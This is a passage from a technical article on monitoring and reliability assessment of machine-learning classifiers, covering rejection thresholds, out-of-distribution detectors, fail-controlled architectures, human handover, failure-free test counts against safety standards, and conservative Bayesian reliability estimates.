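| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Rejected | Right answers lost per error prevented, at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 910 | 90 | 0 | |
| 60% | 890 | 65 | 45 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 850 | 40 | 110 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 770 | 20 | 210 | 4 |
| 99% | 560 | 5 | 435 | 14 |

Availability, the share of inputs that get an answer, falls from 100% to 56.5%. Preventing the last errors requires rejecting many more inputs than preventing the first ones.

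The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does compared with a rejection. If an error does harm $c_e$ and a rejection does harm $c_r$, rejecting an input does less harm on average when its chance of being misclassified exceeds $c_r/c_e$. In the 90–99% band, 15 of 225 answers are wrong, so rejecting the whole band is worthwhile if an error does more than 15 times as much harm as a rejection. For the top band, an error would have to do 113 times as much harm.

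A threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues (2024) tried two thresholds on models that detect network intrusions. One was fixed at 80%. The other was set separately for each model so that 15% of its answers on validation data would fall below the threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
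| Logistic regression | None | 75.5% | 24.5% | 0% |
| | Model-specific | 69.9% | 18.8% | 11.3% |
| | 80% | 36.2% | 1.7% | 62.1% |
| Random forest | None | 87.7% | 12.3% | 0% |
| | Model-specific | 86.4% | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| | 80% | 87.6% | 12.3% | 0.1% |

The 80% threshold removes almost all of the logistic regression's errors, but also more than half of its correct answers. It has almost no effect on the random forest, which gives nearly every answer a probability above 80%. The model-specific threshold works much better for the random forest, but its rejection rate is hard to control. Across three models and three data sets, it rejected between 4% and 21% of test inputs instead of the intended 15%.

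### Distance, disagreement and drift

Distance-based monitors use the features that a neural network computes just before its final decision. The developer runs the training images through the network and records the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and their spread, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a new input $x$ with features $e(x)$, the monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average,

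$$s(x) = \min_c \; (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

and rejects the input if $s(x)$ is too large. The formula measures each difference relative to the normal spread. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 20. An input that differs from the average by 6 and 10 scores $3^2 + 0.5^2 = 9.25$. One that differs by 2 and 30 scores only $1^2 + 1.5^2 = 3.25$, although its raw distance is greater.

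An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. If one model gives "cat" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%. The average is also 50% if both models give 50%, but then they agree that the image is ambiguous. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, separates the two cases:

$$\text{entropy of the average} = \text{average entropy} + \text{disagreement}$$

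An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. The models that disagree have an average entropy of 0.47 bits, and subtracting this from 1 bit gives a disagreement of 0.53 bits. The models that agree have an average entropy of 1 bit, so their disagreement is zero. A monitor can reject inputs with high disagreement, but every model has to run on every input.

SafeML, a method from 2020, compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. For each attribute, the software works out what share of values lies at or below each level, once for the training data ($F_{\text{train}}$) and once for the recent inputs ($F_{\text{recent}}$). It then measures the distance between the two curves. One common distance is the largest gap:

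$$D = \max_v \left| F_{\text{train}}(v) - F_{\text{recent}}(v) \right|$$

If 20% of training images but 65% of the last 100 images are darker than some level, $D$ is at least 0.45. With a training set much larger than 100 images, chance alone would produce a $D$ above about 0.14 only 5% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm.

This comparison can reveal a gradual change that no single input would show. But it works on whole batches, so it cannot pick out one bad input among 99 normal ones, and collecting a batch takes time. The change also may not harm the classifier's performance.

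### Fail-controlled classifiers

Zoppi and colleagues call a classifier "fail-controlled" if other components turn most of its errors into rejections. In a longer paper with the same main title, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) describe nine architectures, most of them adapted from older methods for building reliable software:

| Architecture | When it rejects |
|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | The classifier's built-in trust score is too low |
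| Watchdog timer | The answer arrives too early or too late |
| Input processor | A separate checker finds the input anomalous |
| Output processor | The class probabilities are too low or too evenly spread |
| Safety wrapper | In the experiments, either the input check or the output check fails |
| Recovery blocks | Several monitored classifiers run in turn, and none trusts its answer |
| Voting | Too few classifiers agree |
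| Weighted voting | The same, but classifiers that are rarely wrong count for more |
| Stacking | A further model, trained on the other classifiers' answers and trust scores, decides |

They tested all but the first two. Standard software libraries offer no self-checking classifiers, and a watchdog timer's results depend on the hardware.

Three of the data sets were tables of measurements. The classifier had to distinguish normal operation from network attacks (CICIDS18), software errors (ARANCINO) or leaks in a control system (MetroPT). To create unfamiliar inputs, the researchers removed some types of attack, error or leak from the training data but kept them in the test data, where they made up 20%, 8% and 12% of inputs respectively. The other three sets contained photographs of flowers, faces and food, and the researchers rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered some of them.

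Here are the results for a random forest with an input checker:

| Data | Wrong without checker | Wrong with checker | Rejected | Rejections that prevented an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 12.3% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 44% |
| Software errors | 6.2% | 1.8% | 6.6% | 66% |
| Leaks | 12.6% | Under 0.1% | 12.6% | Over 99% |

The leak data are close to the ideal case, because nearly all of the classifier's errors were on the type of leak missing from its training data, and the checker rejected every example of that type. The checker may do worse on kinds of input that nobody anticipated, because it is a two-class model, which normally has to learn from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

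On average across the three tables, a decision tree alone got 896 of every 1,000 inputs right and 104 wrong. With an input checker, it got 846 right and 16 wrong, and the checker rejected the other 138. Without the checker, the tree would have got 88 of those rejected inputs wrong and 50 right.

Results on photographs were less favourable. With an input checker, an image network called DenseNet was right on 79% of images and wrong on 18%, and the checker rejected the other 3%. With an 80% confidence threshold instead, the network was right on 62% and wrong on 5%, with 33% rejected. However, the same paper reports that the checker rejected 83–99% of unfamiliar images, and that these made up 20% of the test images. The checker must then have rejected at least 17% of all images, not 3%, so its true performance on photographs is unclear.

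Of the architectures that combine several classifiers, voting left the fewest errors. Stacking alone increased the number of correct answers, but only in the two-class problems. Its final model learned that an input the other classifiers reject is probably an attack or a fault, so it never rejected an unfamiliar input from the tables. That may suit an intrusion alarm, but a harmless new program on the network could set it off.

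### How well monitors recognise unfamiliar inputs

Most research on monitors tests the narrower ability to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The unfamiliar inputs are usually photographs of classes that were not in the training data. Researchers call them "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they do not.

Researchers commonly score these monitors in two ways. AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used, measures how often the monitor ranks a familiar input above an unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The other score is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

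In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models trained on ImageNet. On average, monitors based on the models' confidence accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. If 10 of every 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, such a monitor rejects about 4 of them and about 50 familiar ones, so more than 90% of the inputs it rejects are familiar.

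Unfamiliar inputs that resemble a training class can be almost impossible to detect. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A monitor based on Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so it produced nearly the same features for both.

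Inputs that are far from the training data can be hard to detect too. Confidence-based monitors also did no better than guessing on pictures of striped textures, which look nothing like most ImageNet objects. An image that looks unfamiliar to a person can be close to a training class in the features the model uses.

To estimate the best that any feature-based monitor could do, Li and colleagues trained a detector on both familiar images and the unfamiliar ones that a real developer would not have. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on images from across the internet, the detector's AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard set of unfamiliar images that were close to the familiar ones. AUROC increased with model size, but slowly.

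The usual remedies have side effects or limited reach:

- Training a model to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images improved detection on most tests of new classes. It also lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.
- A model trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", also put bottles and cans in "other". It failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
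- Disagreement between models fades as training data accumulate, because the models become more certain of what they have learned. Unfamiliar inputs do not disappear at the same time.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not make a classifier safe, because the classifier can also get familiar inputs wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should detect wrong answers instead. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and an ideal monitor rejects everything outside that scope.

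In their example, a network's accuracy on small photographs falls from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38% as the images become brighter. Nobody can say at what brightness the images become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every image at the first increase in brightness, where accuracy is 80%, would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented.

They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using the known origin of each test image. In most experiments with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. The detector did worse on altered images and on images that an attacker had manipulated.

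The share of errors missed also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a share $\pi$ of inputs belongs to new classes, where every answer is wrong, and the classifier misclassifies a share $e$ of the rest. A perfect detector of new classes then catches this share of all errors:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

If $e$ is 5%, it catches 95% of errors when half of the inputs are new, but only 17% when 1% are new. Benchmarks with many new inputs can therefore make this kind of detection look far more useful than it would be in service.

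The opposite mistake is to reject inputs that the classifier would have got right. In Khokhar and colleagues' software data, the checker rejected 82% of the unfamiliar inputs, which made up 8% of the test data, and these account for almost all of its rejections. Yet the classifier would have got a third of the rejected inputs right, because a new type of error can still be recognisable as an error.

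Some of Li and colleagues' own evidence has this problem. They count it as a failure that monitors for a language model accepted over 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a data set the model was not trained on. But SNLI poses the same task as the training data, with the same three possible answers, so the model may be right about most of those pairs. The criticism is much stronger for new classes, where every answer the monitor accepts is wrong.

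There are still reasons to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats detection as one part of monitoring, which can also show that the inputs as a whole have drifted and that the model and its safety case need updating. Another reason is that developers can count prevented errors only on inputs they have labelled. Even if a classifier is right on an input unlike anything in its tests, developers have no measured success rate to justify trusting it on the next such input. Rejecting these inputs loses some correct answers but avoids relying on untested behaviour.

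Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar inputs in the tests but scoring the monitor on how well it detects the classifier's errors. In their experiments, scoring this way changed the ranking of six monitors, so a buyer who looks only at scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs may choose the wrong one. One monitor, which rejects any input whose features fall outside the range seen in training, caught 75% of errors on average. Excluding misclassified training images when setting that range raised the figure to 77%. About a third of its rejections were unnecessary.

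Later papers that score this way include *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which studies how to choose thresholds, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the method to aircraft that land by camera. The term "out-of-model-scope" has no settled definition, however. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for inputs that do not activate the internal features on which the model relies. The model could still give a wrong answer on an input that activates those features, so buyers should check which definition a supplier uses.

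### When rejecting is safer than answering

A rejection only passes the decision to something else. Suppose the monitor rejects a share $\varphi$ of all inputs, of which $\varphi_m$ would have been errors, and the fallback fails on a share $q$ of the rejected inputs. The monitor prevents $\varphi_m$ errors and the fallback adds $q\varphi$ failures, so the total falls only if

$$q < \frac{\varphi_m}{\varphi}$$

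The right-hand side is the share of rejections that prevented an error. For the random forest on network attacks, the fallback must fail on fewer than 44% of the rejected inputs. For logistic regression with the 80% threshold, the limit is 37%. These limits apply only if all failures are equally harmful. The fallback's failure rate should be measured on the rejected inputs, because they may be harder than average.

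*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies of monitors don't cover what the system should do after the monitor raises an alarm. In self-driving cars, the usual fallbacks are to return control to the driver or to brake hard. Returning control is dangerous if the driver has only seconds to react, and braking hard may cause a crash on a motorway. A simpler backup controller would be better, but it is hard to build one that detects pedestrians without machine learning.

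Less drastic fallbacks sometimes exist. If a classifier cannot distinguish a car from a truck, the system may be able to act on the broader label "vehicle". A drone can inspect a doubtful landing site more closely with a higher-resolution sensor. Khokhar and colleagues point out that rejections fit easily into railway systems, which already treat a component as faulty and move to a safe state if it sends no output for several cycles.

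The fallback also needs enough capacity. If the decision tree above made 1,000 decisions an hour, its monitor would reject 138 of them. A person who needed 30 seconds for each would have 69 minutes of work every hour.

### Handing over to people

In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) tested a rule for deciding which images a person should classify. For each class, they averaged the probabilities that the model produced when it was right. They then measured how far each wrong answer was from this average and used the smallest distance as the threshold. The system accepts an answer only if its distance from the average is below the threshold, and passes the rest to a person.

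They tried the rule on handwritten digits and on small photographs, with models that were 98.5% and 99% accurate. In both tests, only 0.04% of images fell in the range where right and wrong answers overlapped, so the rule would send few right answers to a person.

By design, the rule accepts none of the errors used to set the threshold, but a new error may be closer than all of them and so be accepted. The digit classifier made about 97 errors per digit on its training data. Even if future errors are of the same kind, the next one has a 1 in 98 chance of being closer than all 97. Unfamiliar inputs could be closer still.

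The experiment measured which images the system would hand over to people, but did not test how well people would classify them. If people did no better than the average student under time pressure in the LAION-C tests of distorted photographs, they would misclassify 53% of the rejected images. Handing over would then reduce errors only if the classifier's own answers were wrong on more than 53% of those images. People with more time or another source of information would probably do better, so a test of handover should give them the time and information they would have in service.

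### Monitors that fail with the classifier

A monitor helps only if it works when the classifier fails. If both depend on one camera and the camera freezes on a normal-looking image, the classifier keeps giving the same answer, and a monitor that checks each image separately finds nothing wrong. Checking that the image is still changing would catch this fault, as would comparing the camera's output with a second sensor's.

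A monitor that uses the classifier's features can't detect differences that those features don't capture, as with the cats and dogs. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that instead use a separate network to examine the raw input. These are more independent of the classifier, but they may reject inputs that it handles well and accept some that it does not.

Khokhar and colleagues measured how often separate image networks trained on the same data failed together. With an 80% confidence threshold, DenseNet was wrong on 5.1% of images and InceptionV3 on 6.5%. Both were wrong on about 4%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on no more than about 1%. A second network of this kind would therefore be a poor check on the first one's confident errors.

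A different type of sensor provides a more independent check. Ferreira and colleagues cite systems that compare a camera model's output with lidar measurements, or use a second camera to find objects the first missed. These checks work well for an object's position and shape but are much less useful for deciding what the object is, because lidar may confirm that something is standing in the road without showing whether the classifier was right to call it a signpost.

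## Statistical testing of the overall failure rate

An error rate on a test set describes only the inputs in that set. A buyer needs to know the chance that the classifier will misclassify the next input in service, and how much confidence the tests justify in that figure. Reliability engineers developed methods to estimate both for conventional software, and researchers have adapted them to classifiers.

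### The operational profile

The operational profile gives the probability $\text{Op}(x)$ that the next input will be $x$. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the classifier gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

$$p = \sum_{x} \text{Op}(x)\,F(x)$$

Nobody can list every possible image, so engineers group the inputs and multiply each group's share by its failure rate. Suppose a camera classifier decides whether a railway level crossing is clear. With invented figures for two sites:

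| Condition | Failures per 10,000 images | Share at site A | Share at site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 1 | 70% | 55% |
| Darkness | 5 | 29% | 30% |
| Snow | 100 | 1% | 15% |
| **All conditions** | | **3.2 per 10,000** | **17 per 10,000** |

The same classifier fails five times as often at site B, so a failure rate without a profile is incomplete.

The inferred reliability of a language model also depends on the mix of tasks. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered about 91% of one set of reading questions correctly and 55% of another. Its inferred reliability fell sharply as the second set's share of the mix rose from 10% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same sets, and its inferred reliability hardly changed.

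*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes tests for finding faults from tests for estimating how often failures will occur. A corruption benchmark is mainly for finding faults, because its average score doesn't reflect how often each kind of corruption occurs in use.

Finding and fixing many faults may also do little for reliability. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

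One set of tests can serve both purposes if the tester corrects the weights. At site A, a tester might use snowy images for half of the tests, to measure the failure rate on them precisely, and then give that result a weight of 1% in the overall failure rate.

### How many tests must a classifier pass?

If a classifier fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough tests that a classifier with that rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

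$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

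A classifier that barely meets the requirement will almost certainly fail such a test. Even one that fails on 1 input in 2,000, half the limit in the first row, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row.

The alternative is to run more tests and allow some failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to plan for a true failure rate of about half the limit. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, a standard calculation gives about 20,000 tests with up to 12 failures allowed. A classifier with half the limit's failure rate would then pass about 79% of the time. The tester must fix the number of tests and the allowed failures in advance, since adding tests until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

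Developers of conventional safety-critical software often can't use that alternative. Littlewood and Wright explain that these developers commonly have to remove every known fault, so a failure ends the test and a new test begins after the repair. Developers usually repair a learned classifier by retraining it, which may change its answer to any input, including those it previously got right. The earlier test results then apply only to the classifier as it was before retraining. If the developer also trains on the test images that the classifier got wrong, those images can no longer serve as an independent test.

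### What the standards demand

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For functions that act only occasionally, the maximum failure rate ranges from 1 in 10 uses at level 1 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4. About 30,000 failure-free tests would support a claim at level 4. Requirements in individual industries may be stricter. STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety authority, reported a national requirement that a reactor's emergency shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 uses, which would take about 300,000 failure-free tests to support.

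Functions that run continuously have failure limits per hour, which are much harder to meet. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, considered a classifier that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. At the loosest level in aviation, about one failure per 1,000 hours, it could misclassify only 1 image in 36 million. A tester would need about 108 million correctly classified images to support a claim that it meets this limit. The strictest aviation level, one failure in a billion hours, would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

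The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 got more than 10% of images wrong on their first choice, too many even for level 1. They still got more than 1% wrong when any of their top five choices could count as correct. Lohn concluded that, even on familiar inputs, such classifiers were orders of magnitude less reliable than the components regulators normally certify.

Accuracy has improved since then, but the 5% error rate that the National Academies' committee called excellent in 2025 is still nearly two million times the rate in Lohn's ten-images-a-second example. ImageNet is a hard test with 1,000 classes, so a classifier with a narrower task may do far better.

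The comparison also assumes that every misclassified image is a failure of the whole function, which is often too strict. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from a requirement to detect a particular sign with a probability of at least 0.9998, and works back to the performance needed on each image. The system sees the sign several times and confirms it after a minimum number of detections. For example, if the system gets ten images and needs three detections, a classifier that independently misses the sign in 20% of images would leave it unconfirmed about 8 times in 100,000, while the requirement allows 20.

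That result depends on misses being independent, so a common-cause failure can invalidate it. If snow covers the sign on 1 approach in 1,000 and the classifier misses it in all ten images, the failure rate is at least 100 in 100,000, five times the limit.

### What can invalidate the count

The failure-free calculation is valid only if the tests are independent and drawn from the operational profile, the classifier is fixed, and the reference labels are correct. Video frames are often not independent. If 30,000 frames come from 100 drives, and weather and lighting barely change within a drive, the frames may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. One hundred failure-free drives support only a claim that fewer than about 3% of drives contain a failure.

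Label errors become important at low failure rates. If labellers make 1 mistake per 1,000 test images, a perfect classifier will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests. Someone has to re-examine every apparent failure and look for cases where the classifier and the label are wrong in the same way.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Since labelled tests are expensive, researchers led from the University of Liverpool tried to learn more from each one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine the operational profile with tests of small variations around known inputs. The method has four steps:

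1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Real inputs from different classes usually lie some distance apart, so a small enough cell should contain only one correct label.
2. Estimate how often an input will fall in each cell, by smoothing the collected data into a continuous density.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use, and add up the results.

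With $\text{Op}_i$ for the share of inputs in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ for the failure rate there, the overall failure rate and its upper bound are

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i, \qquad \text{upper bound} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda] + z\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\lambda]$ is the estimate, $\mathbb{V}[\lambda]$ is its variance, and $z$ is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence. The sum has the same form as in the level-crossing example, with thousands of cells instead of three weather conditions.

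The main demonstration uses points on a square, each with one of two labels. The closest points with different labels were about 0.004 apart, so Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They also tried the method on two other sets of points and two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) later revised the method for images.

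| Data | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure rate, Zhao and colleagues | Estimated failure rate, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |

These results are a reason for caution because, for the sparse points, the new estimate is almost ten times lower than the ordinary test error. The method assumes that the collected data represent the operational profile. If the test points do too, the ordinary test error is already a fair estimate of the failure rate.

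Empty cells are a likely cause. Where a cell contains no labelled data, the method takes the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label. If the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts no errors there. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which is consistent with the table, where the gap is largest for the sparse points and smallest for the dense ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that treating the majority answer as correct is a strong assumption where the classifier performs very badly. The assumption is a particular problem for unfamiliar inputs, which tend to fall in empty cells.

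The confidence bounds are also inconsistent with the published variances. For the main example, both papers give an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899%, but putting that variance into the formula gives a bound of about 0.88%. Either the published variances are standard deviations, or the bounds are too low.

The MNIST estimate fell by a factor of 77 between the two papers, although the classifiers had identical training and test errors. The later estimate weights the digits very unevenly, so a few typical ones can dominate it. A safety claim shouldn't depend this much on how the analyst builds the profile.

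### Images and vehicles

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With 250 divisions for each of the 17 attributes in the Navy's mission planner, there would be about $6 \times 10^{40}$ cells. No computer can test that many, and images would need far more.

Zhao and colleagues suggest testing only the most frequently used cells, until they cover, say, 99% of expected inputs. A cautious assessor would assume that the classifier always fails on the remaining 1%, so the estimated failure rate could never be below 1 in 100. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would require tested cells that cover more than 99.99% of expected inputs, and the untested remainder would consist of the rare inputs that worry safety engineers most.

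For images, Dong and colleagues compress each picture into a few numbers that capture its main features. They estimate the operational profile from those numbers, then turn a sample of them back into clean images and test the classifier on small random pixel changes to each. This makes the calculation feasible, but it assumes that the compression keeps everything that affects the classification and that the pixel changes resemble variations that occur in use.

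They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and gas tanks. They used a hazard analysis to trace how misclassifying an object could lead the vehicle too close to it. They then sought to set a tolerable failure rate, ideally by comparing the vehicle with human divers or remote operators, but found too little data on how often people fail at the job. The study therefore shows how to connect a classifier's failure rate to a collision, but does not establish what rate would be safe enough.

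The vehicle's object detector had a mean average precision of 0.92 on test images. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, lowered the estimated misclassification rate but also reduced the mean average precision to 0.85. For a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs, the same training cut precision from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss of this size can make the classifier less reliable overall. For one-way signs, the robot's precision fell from 0.99 to 0.52.

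The method is more practical for classifiers with few inputs. Dong and colleagues also tested CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Their estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 random samples. The comparison checks the sampling method, but not whether the assumed changes to the inputs match real errors in patient records.

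### Conservative Bayesian assessment

The failure-free calculation does not use what an assessor knows before the test. A Bayesian assessment starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The simplest version treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the resulting estimate, $(n_f + 1)/(n + 2)$ for $n_f$ failures in $n$ tests. After 998 tests without a failure, the estimate is 1 in 1,000.

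Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, but they may be able to defend one statement about it. Conservative Bayesian inference calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with that statement would give after the tests.

Suppose that, from the development records and earlier tests, an assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The claim to support is weaker: a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. If all tests succeed, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a formula for the resulting confidence, which for failure-free tests becomes

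$$\text{confidence} = \frac{a(1-t)^n}{a(1-t)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

where $a$ is the initial confidence, $t$ the target rate of 1 in 10,000 and $b$ the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. After 830 tests the first term is 0.9 × 0.920 = 0.828 and the second is 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.044, so the confidence is 95%.

| Initial confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
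| 50% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The assessor with 90% initial confidence needs fewer than a third of the 2,995 tests in the ordinary calculation. But the result can depend heavily on the initial confidence. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no tests. A buyer should therefore ask for the evidence behind the assessor's initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues hoped that their cell-by-cell estimates could provide this evidence, but the estimates still vary too much.

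If one of the 830 tests fails, and the assessor is sure only that the true failure rate is at least 1 in a million, the guaranteed confidence drops from 95% to about 2%. This is because the least favourable prior now puts the 90% probability at that minimum rate, where a failure in 830 tests would be very unlikely.

The method can also allow for tests that may not be independent, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) showed for failure-free tests. Salako and Muhammad found that if the assessor has any doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of successes may mean either that the classifier is good or that conditions have stayed easy throughout, and more tests in the same conditions can't show which.

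### When the records leave out important details

Operational records can provide far more data than a test campaign, but they often lack detail. Salako and Muhammad studied a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes, and can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They asked what happens to a safety claim if the records count failures without stating their type.

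As long as no failures occur, the missing detail makes no difference. In their example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence in a failure rate of about 1 in 10 billion, and reaches 95% confidence in a weaker limit after a long run of successes. If the monitor then fails once after about 900 billion successes, the assessor needs further successes to regain that confidence:

| What the assessor uses | Further successes needed |
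|---|---|
| Only the total number of failures | About 10 billion |
| The type of failure, and a minimum rate for each type | About 10 trillion |
| The type of failure, and a minimum only for the overall rate | No number is enough |

The last row follows from an extreme prior that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Under that prior, a good monitor sometimes raises false alarms but almost never misses a danger. One missed danger is then such strong evidence that the monitor is bad that later successes can't reverse it. Evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both kinds of error would rule out this prior, which is why the second row is finite.

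An assessor who uses only the total number of failures, without separating false alarms from missed dangers, can reach a conclusion that is too optimistic, even with a method designed to be conservative. If the types of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two types and using the lowest. It is better to record the type of each failure. For a classifier whose sensors can fail, the records should also include the condition of the input, so that engineers can calculate a failure rate for each condition.

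A large fleet could collect this much data. At ten decisions a second, 10,000 cars would make 900 billion decisions in about 104 days of continuous driving. It is much harder to establish whether each decision was correct. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the study doesn't account for errors in those simulations.

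The study also doesn't cover records from conditions that differ from future use. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. In the level-crossing example, 30,000 failure-free images from site A would support a limit of 1 in 10,000 there. Only about 300 of them would show snow, which would support a limit of about 1 in 100 on snow images. At site B, where 15% of images show snow, those tests couldn't rule out an overall failure rate of 15 in 10,000.

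## Test results broken down by attribute priority

The Navy tables break results down by attribute priority rather than by weather, as in the level-crossing example. Before relying on such a breakdown, a buyer needs to know how the developer ranked the attributes, which groups the ranking produced, and how many tests each group received.

### Three groups and one total

A driverless tram, for example, might have a classifier that labels each object on the track ahead as a person or something else. The classifier's primary attributes are the object's outline from a lidar and its heat pattern from a thermal camera. Two secondary attributes, the object's speed from a radar and its position relative to the rails, are always available. All figures for the tram are invented.

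| Attributes available | Success rate | Share of demands, normal | Failures per 10,000 demands, normal | Share of demands, winter | Failures per 10,000 demands, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both primary | 99.5% | 90% | 45 | 82% | 41 |
| One primary | 97% | 8% | 24 | 8% | 24 |
| Secondary only | 70% | 2% | 60 | 10% | 300 |
| **All** | | | **129** | | **365** |

In normal operation the overall success rate is 98.7%. Secondary-only inputs make up 2% of demands but account for almost half of the failures. In winter, ice often covers both primary sensors, which raises the share of secondary-only inputs to 10%. The overall success rate then falls to about 96.4% and failures nearly triple, although the classifier has not changed.

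As at the level crossing, this change can be predicted from the group rates but not from the overall rate. The prediction assumes that the group rates stay the same in winter. They may not, because people move differently on ice, which could make the radar's speed reading less useful and lower the 70% rate.

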